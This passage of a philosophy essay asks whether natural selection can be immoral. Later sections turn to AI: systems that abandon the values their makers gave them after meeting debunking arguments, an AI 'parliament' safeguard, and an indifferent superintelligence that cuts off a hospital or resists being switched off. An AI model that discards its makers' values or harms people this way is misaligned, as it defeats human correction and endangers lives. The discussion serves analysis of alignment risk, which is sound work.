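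### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Kant held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that someone ought to do something only if it is possible for them to do it. Bacteria cannot avoid making people ill and natural selection cannot spare the young, so it is false that either of them ought to have acted differently.

But people often say that something ought to be so without implying that anyone can make it so. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick distinguished two senses of "ought". In the narrow sense, what people ought to do is something they could bring about by choice. In the wider sense, I may say that I ought to feel as a better person would, though I cannot produce the feeling at will, or that my country's laws ought to be different, though nobody can change them alone. Sidgwick thought that the wider sense "cannot conveniently be discarded". Broad added the example that virtue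 ought to be rewarded.

Moore (1922), in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, found the same ambiguity in the Ten Commandments. A thief can nearly always avoid stealing, so the rule against theft can be what Moore called a rule of duty. Few people can avoid ever wanting what belongs to a neighbour, so the rule against coveting is an "ideal rule", which tells us what would be a duty if it were in our power. Moore noted that this difference roughly matches the familiar distinction between what we ought to do and what we ought to be.

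In the wider sense of "ought", the thousand people ought not to have died, even if no particular person failed in a duty. Ord's example is that Oxford ought to have a temperate climate in the twenty-third century, which does not seem to be any one person's obligation.

W. D. Ross thought this use of "ought" was a mistake. In the lecture *The Nature of Rightness and Obligation*, he argued that we can properly say virtue ought to be rewarded only if we think some being, human or divine, can and ought to see that it is. Otherwise, we can say only that an arrangement in which virtue goes unrewarded is bad. Ross may have been too strict about English, since people do say such things and understand each other. But his translation loses little in the case of the epidemic, because "they ought not to have died" and "it is very bad that they died" give a bystander the same reason to help.

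The wider sense gives much less support for accusing the bacteria themselves. On Moore's account, "the bacteria ought not to have killed them" would mean that the bacteria would have had a duty to spare the city if they had been able to. We know what "able" means for a man who covets his neighbour's house, because he is already a being with duties and only lacks control over one of his feelings. Bacteria that were able to have duties would have to be a completely different kind of thing. The same is true of natural selection, so we can say that a langur infant ought not to have died, but not that natural selection had a duty to save it.

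"Ought implies can" also limits what we can demand of people, though it seldom excuses doing nothing. Moen (2016), in *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, imagines a poor peasant who lives next to a concentration camp and can do nothing to stop what happens there. Moen argues that the peasant should still acknowledge how bad it is, look for ways to help, and be ready if a prisoner escapes. What people can do may depend on whether they act together. Ord points out that no individual could reverse climate change by wanting to, but many people might if they all wanted to.

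### Does "immoral" add anything to "bad"?

On Darwall's view, we can still condemn people who cannot hear us. A historian can call a long-dead king's massacre wrong because the king could have understood the demand to spare his victims when he gave the order. Natural selection could never have understood any demand. When Williams called it immoral, he could address only his readers, and he wanted them to oppose it. They could have opposed its results just as firmly if he had called those results terrible instead.

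The comparison with institutions is harder to dismiss. We call slavery unjust even though no single person designed it, and we mean more than that it is bad, because it would still be unjust if it made a society richer and happier on average. But John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the way nature distributes talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. Institutions last because people obey and enforce their rules, and we can demand that those people stop. No one keeps natural selection going in this way, so the injustice of slavery does not show that a process without an author can be immoral.

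The comparison also fails because we would condemn slavery even if it had good results, whereas Williams objected only to the results of natural selection, so his objection would not apply if those results were good.

The epidemic is just as important to ethics even if we don't call it immoral. Moore thought that moral philosophers have to study the idea of "good", in the sense of worth having for its own sake, although it is not strictly a moral idea. He noted that Aristotle's *Ethics* starts from the good for human beings and mentions duty only in passing.

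Using "wrong" for anything with worse results than an alternative would also make the word less useful. The city would have been better off without the poisoner, and the same is true of the bacteria, but a court that finds that the poisoner did wrong is saying more than this. A global consequentialist can answer that words often have several senses, and that we talk about the wrong key without blaming the key. But the wrong key is only the one that does not open a particular lock, and Malle's sample of American English suggests that "morally wrong" has hardly any established use of this kind.

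Pettit and Smith's definition also conflicts with ordinary senses of "right". McElwee imagines a detective who would sleep better if he believed that Jones, a suspect in the cells, was the murderer. If the right belief is the one with the best results, the detective's comfort counts in favour of believing that Jones is guilty. But when detectives ask what it is right to believe, they mean what the evidence supports. Good results could at most give him a reason to try to acquire the belief. Global consequentialists can avoid these problems by following Parfit and using "best" and "worst", rather than "right" and "wrong", for everything except acts. They can still say how bad an epidemic or a process is without calling it wrong.

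### The same deaths under each theory

The table compares the verdicts on the original two cases, in which nobody could have stopped the epidemic in time. The last column lists why anyone who could have prevented either disaster would have had a duty to do so.

| Theory | Epidemic | Poisoning | Reason to prevent either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Bad, but no wrong act | Bad and wrong | Fewer people would die |
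| Global consequentialism ("right" for everything) | Bad, and wrong if something better could have taken its place | Bad and wrong | Fewer people would die |
| Global consequentialism ("right" for acts only) | Worse than its absence | Bad and wrong | Fewer people would die |
| Kant | An ill, but not an evil | Wrong, from an evil will | A duty to help people in need |
| Scanlon | Bad, but no one broke a principle | Wrong | Victims could reject a principle that let others ignore them |
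| Darwall | Bad, but no one to address | Wrong, against a demand the victims could make | The suffering is bad, and victims may also be entitled to demand help |
| Virtue ethics | Bad, but no vice | Vicious | Compassion |

Every theory in the table condemns the poisoner, and only one leaves room for calling the epidemic wrong. On all of them, though, anyone who can prevent such deaths has a reason to do so, whoever or whatever causes them. Kant's example of the duty to help is a prosperous man who sees others in great hardship and decides that it is no concern of his. Kant argued that the man could not will that everyone be so indifferent, because he might one day need help himself. The argument applies whether the hardship came from a thief or a bad harvest. Ordinary judgements are similar, as with Jamieson's boulder. In an example that Moen adapts from Peter Singer, a passer-by seems to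 have about as strong a duty to save a drowning child who slipped into a pond as one who was pushed.

One could object that the poisoning is worse because it also shows contempt for its victims. Pettit thinks that some consequences of an act depend on the attitude behind it, such as the respect we give people when we act out of respect for them. If so, the poisoner's disrespect for his victims may count as a further bad result, which could give us an additional reason to stop him before he acts. But once the toxin is in the water, an antidote saves lives just as a cure for the epidemic would, and a doctor with only enough medicine for one of the two cities would have no obvious reason to prefer the poisoned one.

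There is less agreement when the victims are animals. Kant thought that we have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people less sympathetic to one another. A deer cannot reject a principle or make a demand, so contractualists and Darwall need another reason to help it. Scanlon accepted that an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it, apart from anything we owe to one another. Consequentialists who count animal suffering already have a reason to help the deer, and a compassionate person may also care about it.

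These disagreements are about who matters, and they would remain even if a person had injured the deer. They don't justify caring about animals while ignoring any suffering that humans did not cause. Moen calls this attitude a second kind of anthropocentrism. The ordinary kind treats the victim's species as decisive, while this kind treats the species of whoever caused the harm as decisive.

Whether a harm has a culprit affects who has a reason to prevent it. Only people who might have protected the city could have had a reason to prevent the deaths from the epidemic. In the poisoning, the man with the toxin also had a reason to prevent the deaths, and he could have done so by leaving the reservoir alone.

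## Can nature itself set the standard of right and wrong?

Moral naturalism is the view that moral facts exist and are facts about the natural world. It may seem to rule out condemning natural selection. If nature sets the standard of right and wrong, saying that nature falls short of it sounds like saying that the standard metre is too short.

Naturalists disagree about which natural facts are the moral ones. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer looked to the direction of evolution, John Dewey to the conditions in which people now live, and Philippa Foot to the way of life of each species. The Cornell realists think goodness and badness are natural properties, much as health and disease are. On their view, natural selection can be bad, just as a climate can be unhealthy.

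### From "evolved" to "good"

Spencer argued that whatever drives evolution among organisms is also what people ought to promote. Ruse (2009) explains in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* that Spencer saw struggle and selection at work in society and concluded that the state should leave people to compete. In 1851 Spencer called defenders of the Poor Law, which provided relief for the destitute, "spurious philanthropists", because he thought preventing present misery would cause greater misery later.

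Other people drew different conclusions from evolution. Julian Huxley, a biologist and the grandson of Thomas Henry Huxley, wanted scientists to help plan the state, and admired the American government's dams in the Tennessee Valley. The biologist Edward O. Wilson concluded that people should save the rainforests.

G. E. Moore attacked this way of arguing in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved society is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it is a sensible question, and Spencer's critics often answered no. Moore thought that, for any natural property, it would always remain an open question whether something with that property is good. He called identifying goodness with such a property the naturalistic fallacy. Philosophers often combine his argument with David Hume's older point that we cannot infer what ought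 to be from what is the case alone.

Wilson was not persuaded. He said that scientists often move from one kind of description to another, as when they start with moving molecules and end with the pressure of a gas. But physicists can do this because they know that pressure is the force per unit area that molecules exert as they hit the walls of their container. Wilson needed a similar account of how evolution is connected with goodness.

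According to Ruse, evolutionary moralists usually rely on progress. They think evolution moves from worse to better, so people should help it continue. Ruse doubts that anyone can measure this progress. The AIDS virus is more successful than the gorilla in biological terms, but nobody thinks it is morally superior. Even if living things had steadily become more complex, we could still ask whether complexity is good. For example, a parasite that needs three hosts has a more complicated life than one that needs only one, but the added complexity does not benefit the extra hosts.

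### Did Williams make the same mistake backwards?

Ruse accused George Williams of committing the naturalistic fallacy in reverse, by inferring that things are bad because they evolved. If facts about evolution cannot justify calling something right, Ruse argued, they cannot justify calling it wrong either. Williams had described his own position in similar terms, writing that he was defending the "antithesis" of the naturalistic fallacy, "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not".

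But if Williams had made that inference, he would have had to condemn the human hand. Instead, he described with some pleasure how natural selection for swinging through trees had led to an organ that can turn a doorknob, and he had no objection to the Good Samaritan using his hands to help a stranger. The word "normally" also suggests that he did not make the inference. Someone who says that a factory's kettles are normally faulty must already have some idea of what a kettle should do, and is not defining a faulty kettle as one that came from that factory.

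Williams judged natural selection by whether its results are repugnant, and by Huxley's ideal of "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Neither standard comes from biology. Roughly, he argued that natural selection regularly leads animals to kill infants, that these deaths are bad, and that natural selection therefore regularly has bad results. This does not violate Hume's rule, because the second premise is a value judgement. Ruse himself made similar judgements. He thought that people have an obligation to fight diseases because diseases harm others.

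Ruse was right, though, that the biology could not justify Williams's standard, and Williams hardly tried to justify it any other way. He said that, like everyone, he had opinions about what the world ought to be like, and in his reply to the critics he declined to discuss what kind of world is worth striving for. A naturalist can therefore still argue that Williams chose the wrong standard.

### Dewey's reply to Huxley

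Thomas Henry Huxley had compared society to a garden, which survives only while the gardener keeps nature out. The American philosopher John Dewey answered him in 1898, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Dewey agreed that a garden needs constant work, but pointed out that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The vegetables may be foreign to that piece of ground, but they still belong to nature, as do the sunlight and water they need.

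Spencer had made a similar point more bluntly. According to Seth's *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), Spencer asked what "the ethical man" was a product of, if not the cosmic process. Huxley had already conceded the point in a note, where he compared ethics to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine and limits its speed. The concession barely weakens his argument, because we can still side with one part of nature against another. Seth thought Huxley had chosen his words badly but was right to separate the origin of a moral feeling from its merit, since immoral feelings evolved too.

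Dewey also made the more ambitious claim that whoever is fittest for all the conditions of human life is also the best. He reasoned that fitness depends on conditions, and that human conditions now include society, with its habits, demands and ideals. He imagined a leader of an early tribe who refuses to let it kill its sick and old members. The leader says that caring for them uses up food, but that it will teach the tribe to plan ahead and make its members so loyal that no tribe without such habits can defeat it.

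Dewey did not think people have to fight their animal impulses, either. He thought an impulse is neither moral nor immoral until someone trains it, and that courage and patience are trained impulses. He attributed the conflict Huxley saw between ethics and nature to the strain of adapting old habits to new conditions. He joked that when animals first moved onto land, an "embryonic Huxley" might have told them that their future depended on combating the process that had kept them alive in the water.

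This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that biology gives us a reason to abandon the weak. But the leader's speech would lose its force if a rival tribe left its sick to die and won anyway. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries, and the people who prospered most in them were not the most moral. Dewey answered part of this objection by saying that the fit must also be able to cope with change. That helps only if the change is for the better, since a slave-owner might adapt skilfully to a dictatorship.

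Dewey also held that the moral differs from the non-moral only because the natural process became conscious in human beings. If so, natural selection was neither moral nor immoral before there were people. That is a reason not to call it wrong, but the starvation it involved over millions of years could still have been bad.

### Is evolution valuable in itself?

Many environmental ethicists think that evolution is morally valuable and that human interference can destroy this value. Rohwer (2023), in *Evolution Is Not Good*, rejects both claims. Evolution has no set course for people to divert it from, because chance and historical accidents affect every lineage. Animals also influence their own evolution. Beavers that dam a stream, for example, change which traits will be useful to their descendants. Rohwer therefore sees no moral difference between natural selection and the artificial selection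 that breeders practise.

These are good reasons to doubt that human involvement ruins evolution, but they don't show that evolution had no value to begin with. In The New Atlantis, Ruse suggested that people read this value into nature. He would be the first to protest if a mining company tore the tops off the mountains around Stellenbosch in South Africa, but he would hardly care about another ugly factory in Gary, Indiana. Someone who believes nature has value of its own could reply that Gary has already lost most of that value.

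It is more useful to separate the process of evolution from what it has produced. Suppose that one forest evolved over millions of years and that engineers built another exactly like it last week. If the first is still worth more, it must be because of its history, as an old cathedral is worth more than a perfect copy. But if labourers died building the cathedral, its age and beauty do not make their deaths any less bad. Similarly, evolution might have some value of its own and still have caused terrible harm.

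### What makes a good wolf?

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot judged each living thing by its species' way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that, on this view, we cannot recognise that an animal is eating without some idea of what normally nourishes its kind. The growth of a fern, unlike that of a rubbish heap, can go wrong.

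*Foot's Grammar of Goodness* gives an example of such a judgement: Asian elephants have four legs, Annie is an Asian elephant with three, and so Annie is defective in that respect. An unusual trait is not always a defect, since a blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head may live as well as any other.

Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that shares the meat but takes no part in the hunt is defective in Foot's sense, even if it grows fat. Levy (2009) notes that such defects need not harm the animal that has them, and gives the further example of a honeybee that does not dance. By this standard, a good wolf hunts with its pack and kills well. A wolf that spared sheep out of pity would presumably be a bad wolf.

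Foot's theory therefore gives us no reason to condemn a wolf for killing, but it is not a defense of natural selection. Natural selection is not a living thing, so it has no way of life to fall short of. Calling an animal a good wolf also doesn't imply that it is good for wolves to exist. For example, a tapeworm with a strong grip is a good tapeworm, even though its host would be better off with a defective one.

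The langurs raise a harder problem. If killing infants after a takeover is part of how male langurs live, a male that doesn't do it may be defective on Foot's account. Foot could perhaps accept this about monkeys, but an equally brutal standard for people would be intolerable. Jordan discusses a dilemma of this kind from the philosopher Scott Woodcock: either Foot's account has morally objectionable results, or it relies on a standard that doesn't come from natural norms. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard for people isn't based on what is typical of them, but denies that this ruins the theory.

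Foot said that human good is not the same as plant or animal good. Infertility is a defect in a human body, but choosing not to have children need not be a defective choice. People act on reasons, so judging them requires asking how well they reason and choose. A vice is a defect of the will, and others may blame a person for it. Foot discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. His choice would be a failure if measured by number of descendants, but Foot thought he acted rationally and well.

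This makes Foot's theory more plausible, but it also means much less of the human standard comes from biology. Some critics doubt that biology supports even the standard for animals, because species have no fixed way of life and keep changing through natural selection. Foot's defenders reply that biologists could not identify living things at all without some idea of how each kind lives. If the defenders are right, a wolf that pitied the sheep would be a bad wolf, even though a person who pities them may be a good human being.

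### A standard for something with no species

Schwartz (2017) points out in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* that Foot's natural goodness properly applies only to living organisms and their parts, characteristics and operations. An artificial agent belongs to no species, so anyone who wants to judge one in Foot's way has to find some other standard.

We could judge an AI system as a tool, by how well it does what its makers want. By that standard, the machine that cut off power to a hospital may have been excellent, since it kept the grid in balance. But calling it a good tool is not moral praise, just as calling a tapeworm a good example of its kind is not.

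We could also judge the agent by a standard of its own. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* imagines an advanced AI whose virtues would be very strange to us because its body, needs, perception and sense of time would differ so much from ours. Human beings need to trust one another, which is part of the case for calling honesty a virtue. A machine that needed only electricity might not have this need. It could then lie to everyone and still be a fine example of its kind, as a wolf is when it kills well, but the people it lied to would reasonably want it judged by a different standard.

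A follower of Kant would say that all beings able to act on reasons are subject to the same moral requirements, whatever they are made of. Foot could not easily agree, because she thought that reasoning well about what to do depends on what one's species needs. Her argument for justice starts from human needs, so it may not apply to a being that has none of them.

Finally, we could ask how the agent affects people and animals instead of looking for a standard for its kind. This would tell us whether its effects are bad, though not whether it acted wrongly. Foot's standard for human beings would still apply to the engineers who decided to build it. This approach seems safest for her followers because they can take it without first settling whether a machine has anything like a way of life.

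### Badness as a natural fact

The Cornell realists, including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon of Cornell University, answer Moore's argument by comparing "good" with "water". "Water" does not mean the same as "H₂O", and for a long time people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, but chemists discovered that it was. In the same way, "good" might refer to a natural property even though no definition says so.

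In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd argued that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and cooperation. Health is a similar cluster. Someone who sleeps well is more likely to have a sound heart and resist infection, but none of these alone is what "healthy" means. Sturgeon argued that moral facts can explain events, as when people rebel against a government because it is unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw ethics as an empirical inquiry that identifies natural facts but does not reduce to any other science.

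If this is right, whether natural selection is bad is a question of fact. Infanticide and starvation prevent animals from getting what they need, just as disease does. But Boyd's cluster consists of human goods, so a Cornell realist who wants to condemn infanticide among langurs has to show that the needs of langurs count too. And since natural selection makes no choices, the theory could more easily support calling it bad than calling it wrong.

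Boyd also had to explain why "good" refers to one natural property rather than another. He thought a word refers to whatever property regulates its use so that what people say with the word tends to become more accurate over time. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to this view with an argument they called Moral Twin Earth.

They adapted a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. If one of them says that water is not H₂O, they are not contradicting us, because they are talking about a different liquid.

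On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise each other. Suppose that our use of these words is regulated by which acts have the best results, and theirs by certain strict duties. We call it right to kill one person to save five, and they call it wrong. On Boyd's theory, both groups could be correct, as with the two kinds of water. Yet we seem to disagree, and we would have to settle the question if we needed to act together. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the properties that regulate moral words do not fix what those words mean.

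The philosopher David Copp replied that the words might be used in similar enough ways for us to translate one as the other, even if they refer to different properties. That could explain why we seem to disagree. His reply has some merit, because people can also seem to disagree when they are asking different questions, as Williams and Ruse sometimes did when Williams was thinking about results and Ruse about intentions. The objection is a serious problem for Boyd's account of how "good" gets its meaning. It casts much less doubt on the claim that an infant langur's death is bad, since anyone who rejects Boyd's account can still accept that claim.

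### Why trust a conscience that evolved?

Ruse also objected to Williams that natural selection apparently made our moral sense, just as it made the snake's fangs. If its products are so bad, why should we trust a moral sense that condemns it? Ruse thought Williams had only two possible replies, both unattractive. He could say that our moral sense comes from outside biology, perhaps from God, which would contradict much of what he had written. Or he could say that it evolved and is good, but then natural selection can produce good things.

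Williams could accept that natural selection sometimes produces good things. Surgeons have learned a great deal from treating wounded soldiers, and a pacifist can be grateful for this without thinking better of war. In his reply, Williams called morality "an accidental capability" of a process that normally works against it.

This explains how a bad process could have given us something good, but not why we should trust our moral sense. In philosophy, debunking arguments challenge a belief on the basis of its evolutionary origin. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native there, but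 you no longer have any reason to hold it.

A rule of probability shows why. Let a be the probability that you would hold the belief if it were true, and b the probability that you would hold it if it were false. Then

odds after noticing the belief = odds before × (a / b)

The pill works whether or not there are baobabs in Australia, so a and b are equal, and your having the belief is no evidence that it is true. If you had seen the trees yourself, a might be 0.99 and b 0.01, and having the belief would multiply the odds that it is true by 99. A debunker says that natural selection gave us our values the way the pill gave you your belief. The comparison is not exact, because basic moral principles may be necessary truths. If they are, it is hard to say what we would have believed had they been false.

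An accidental ability can still be reliable if we have a way to check it. Knowing that there is no largest prime number didn't help our ancestors have more children, but we can check the proof. Williams described a process, taken from the philosopher Peter Singer, that might provide a similar check on moral beliefs. If the chief of the Eastern Mohawks wants a trade agreement with the Western Mohawks, he has to argue that it will benefit all Mohawks. As people deal with more groups, they have to give reasons that more people can accept. This may make our values more consistent and less partial, though it cannot show that the values we started with were correct.

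### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued against moral realism, which she defined as the view that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and a realist must say whether this influence had anything to do with the moral truth.

If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, we would need remarkable luck for our values to be even roughly correct. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If moral realists say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is available. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children was good.

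Street concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes. In Dale and Saad's summary, she held that they are what a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral views. On her view, the moral truth might have been different if we had evolved differently. Darwin had imagined that if people grew up like hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Humans who reflect on animal suffering could still correctly call natural selection bad on Street's view, but bee-like people might correctly deny it.

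Some realists reply that Street's argument would also undermine beliefs we have good reason to keep. This reply is weak for beliefs based on eyesight, since ancestors who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge were more likely to die, but it is stronger for beliefs about abstract subjects such as mathematics. Other realists say that when an argument casts doubt on so many of our beliefs at once, we may have more reason to reject the argument than the beliefs.

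The philosopher David Enoch looked for a third factor that could connect natural selection with moral truth. If survival is at least somewhat good, then natural selection would push creatures towards valuing something good even if none of them could detect goodness, because it tends to make them value their survival. The obvious objection is that this assumes survival is good, which is one of the evolved values in dispute. Enoch's reply also does little to help Williams, because an infanticidal langur and the infant's mother both want what will help their own offspring.

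Other debunking arguments apply to only some of our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines confidence in selfish values but not in impartial concern for everyone. Caring about yourself and your children obviously helps to pass on your genes, and caring about a stranger or a langur helps much less. This supports Williams, who relied on impartial concern and thought that family loyalty deserved suspicion. But people who care about everyone still need to know what is good for everyone, and natural selection surely helped to make us think that pain is bad. That belief may still be justified if feeling pain is enough to show us that it is bad.

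Ruse accepts a more radical conclusion than Street's. He calls morality an illusion that our genes produce to make us cooperate, and thinks it works partly because we believe it is not one. He compares moral rules to the baseball rule that three outs end a team's turn at bat, which has no higher authority behind it. But this view undermines Williams's judgement no more than any other moral judgement. If the rules allow us to say that killing a child is bad, it is hard to see why they would stop us from saying the same about whatever keeps causing such deaths.

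### Debunking and the values given to AI

AI engineers have to decide what values their systems should act on. Many proposals use human preferences, but Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists and that humanity's moral record is poor. Debunking arguments give another reason for doubt, because even decent people's preferences may come from a process that had nothing to do with moral truth.

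If the most sweeping debunking argument were sound, engineers would have no trustworthy values to give an AI system. They could tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement, so the argument would undermine it too. Even a bad argument could cause trouble. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer with misleading evidence that all her values are mistaken, and they think she should not simply build those values into a machine.

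Narrower arguments could help engineers improve a system's values. Suppose people want AI systems to ignore the interests of digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors. That would be a reason not to build this bias in. Such corrections would still be needed on Street's view. Someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but this belief might be ruled out under the procedure that determines moral truth, once the procedure included facts about how the belief evolved.

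An AI system might also come across debunking arguments itself and change its values. Dale and Saad consider several ways to prevent this, and each has a flaw:

- Engineers could remove the arguments from the training data, but the premises are scattered through so much text that they would probably miss some. A capable system might also notice the gap and wonder what they were hiding.
- They could train the system to ignore such arguments, but this may not work on a highly capable one.
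- They could train it to accept all of them, but it would then soon lose the values they had given it.
- They could train it to accept only the good ones, but it might learn the wrong lesson. A system that learned to reject prejudice against animals because of its tribal origins might also reject the special importance of friends and family.

An AI system that reasons about where values come from could also reason about the origin of its own. Humans chose those values, and humans are products of natural selection who often influence each other's values in ways that have little to do with truth. The system could then doubt its makers' judgement for much the same reason that Ruse gave for doubting our moral sense.

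Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to respond too little to debunking arguments than too much. A powerful system that keeps a mistaken value can be dangerous, but people may be able to correct it later. Almost any system that suddenly abandons good values can also be dangerous. They therefore suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. In their example, one member is a utilitarian, another reasons from duties, and the third relies on common-sense morality.

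To test it, researchers would give the members fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the rules require unanimity, a single vote against would save the victim.

This helps more when the members make different mistakes. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling for a bad argument, all three will fall for it only once in a thousand times. But suppose they are copies of one model with different instructions, and 5 per cent of bad arguments exploit a weakness they all share. Then all three will fall for the argument at least once in 20 times, which is 50 times as often.

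The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't in combat or on a motorway, where a car that waits for its parliament to agree may hit the vehicle in front.

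## Would a superintelligence do wrong, or only cause harm as natural selection does?

If engineers fail to give a superintelligence good values, it may harm people without hating them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because their bodies are usable material. Natural selection has nothing against caterpillars either, and the likeness suggests an argument:

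1. Natural selection is not immoral.
2. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people would be like natural selection in every way that matters to whether something is immoral.
3. Therefore, the harm it did would not be immoral.

This parity argument is valid if "immoral" has the same meaning throughout. If it means "bad", the first premise is doubtful, because many results of natural selection are terrible, and the conclusion is plainly false, because turning people into paperclips would be terrible too. The argument is a serious challenge only if "immoral" means wrong or blameworthy.

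### Blind nature and blind intelligence

The comparison with natural selection comes from people who worry about AI, and none of them uses it to excuse a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to treat superintelligence as a threat to human survival. His essay *An Alien God* begins with the purposes people see in nature, such as a rabbit's legs for running and a fox's jaws for tearing. *Evolution As Alien God*, an AI Alignment Forum summary of the idea, describes evolution as a powerful, stupid, slow and "utterly uncaring" god that works at cross-purposes in rabbits and wolves. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky calls evolution a "blind idiot god" and contrasts it with a human engineer, who would not have built the retina backwards.

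In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky distrusts intelligence as well as nature. Carlsmith's "deep atheist" gives up both belief in God and the hope that anything else, such as nature or reason, will prove good by itself. On this view, intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but does not determine what it wants, so a brilliant machine may have no more concern for people than a forest fire has. Carlsmith sums this up as "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified". Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, expects superintelligence to test the friendliness of the universe in a new way. He also suspects that friendliness and hostility are parochial notions, since a shark feels little that we would recognise as empathy, but he thinks people could make these notions less parochial.

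Being part of nature does not exempt minds from moral judgment, since murderers are part of nature too. Yudkowsky himself treats the presence of a mind as important. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, he wrote, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that he would have called the death evil "if any sentient mind had committed such an act", but that he did not believe the universe to be evil. A superintelligence would be a mind, though perhaps not a sentient one, so Yudkowsky's remark counts against the parity argument more than for it.

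### Four ways to differ from natural selection

The claim that an indifferent superintelligence would be like natural selection in every relevant way is easier to test one feature at a time.

| | Natural selection | Wolf | Adult human | Indifferent superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the victim | No | As prey | As a person | In great detail |
| Foresees the harm | No | Moments ahead | Usually | Better than any human |
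| Has alternatives | No | Few, if it is hungry | Usually | Many |
| Responds to moral reasons | No | Probably not | Usually | Not if it is truly indifferent |

Suppose that the machine running the power grid has to reduce demand on a cold night. If it cuts off a hospital, it will pay no penalties and 12 patients will die. If it cuts off an aluminium smelter, it will pay £300,000 and nobody will die. It chooses whichever plan has the lower score, where

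score = C + vD

C is the penalty in pounds, D is the number of deaths the machine predicts, and v is how much each death counts. The hospital plan scores 12v and the smelter plan scores 300,000, so the machine cuts off the hospital whenever v is below 25,000. For an indifferent machine, v is zero, so it would cut off the hospital even if 12,000 people were going to die.

The equation for how gene frequencies change also makes no allowance for suffering, but that is because it has no term for D. The grid machine may have calculated D carefully, perhaps to predict how much power the wards will use next week, and it then multiplies the result by zero. People call both indifferent, but only the machine ignores information it has.

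A superintelligence with large plans would have to represent people in detail, because people might help it or try to switch it off. Representing people is not enough to make it capable of wrongdoing, since a guided missile also represents its target. Foreseeing harm is not enough either, since a seismologist may foresee an earthquake and be unable to prevent it. But the grid machine both foresaw the harm and could have avoided it.

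A defender of the parity argument could reply that the machine had no real alternative, because it was bound to cut off the hospital as long as v was zero. But if the laws of nature settle everything, a murderer was also bound to kill, given his brain and circumstances. When we ask whether he could have spared his victim, we usually mean that he would have succeeded if he had decided to. In that sense the machine could have cut off the smelter, because the switch worked. Some philosophers think free choice requires more than this, but they then have to explain how human beings have it. Natural selection has no alternatives even in the weaker sense, because it makes no decisions.

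It is harder to say that the machine responds to moral reasons. If someone tells a human dispatcher that the hospital she is about to cut off has patients on ventilators, she will probably cut off the smelter instead. The machine already has this information, and it doesn't change what the machine does. In this respect the machine is more like a wolf, which would go on chasing a sheep whatever anyone told it about sheep.

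So the second premise is false as it stands, but the argument would be better with a wolf in place of natural selection, because a wolf acts on purpose. Regan held that a wolf still does no wrong, because it cannot use moral reasons to decide what to do. If an indifferent superintelligence cannot respond to such reasons either, perhaps it does no wrong. To assess this version, we need to know what a being must be able to do before its acts can be wrong.

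### Evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders require very little of an agent before they call the harm it does evil. They sort agents by whether they are natural or artificial and by whether they regulate themselves. A flood is natural and does not regulate itself, while people and animals are natural and do. Pollution is artificial but does only what human activity makes it do, so they count its harm as moral evil. They put harm from software that regulates itself in a separate category, "artificial evil." They compare the software's makers to parents, who may share the blame for what their child does but do not normally inherit it. They compare the software itself to a pet, which can do a great deal of damage without being responsible for any of it.

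*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) takes the idea further. It defines an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it changes. Such an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within some threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it. The agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, and the paper calls the result "mind-less morality". On this account, if software that controls a drug pump learns from each patient and one day gives a dose above the safe limit, the software is evil, though nobody would hold it responsible.

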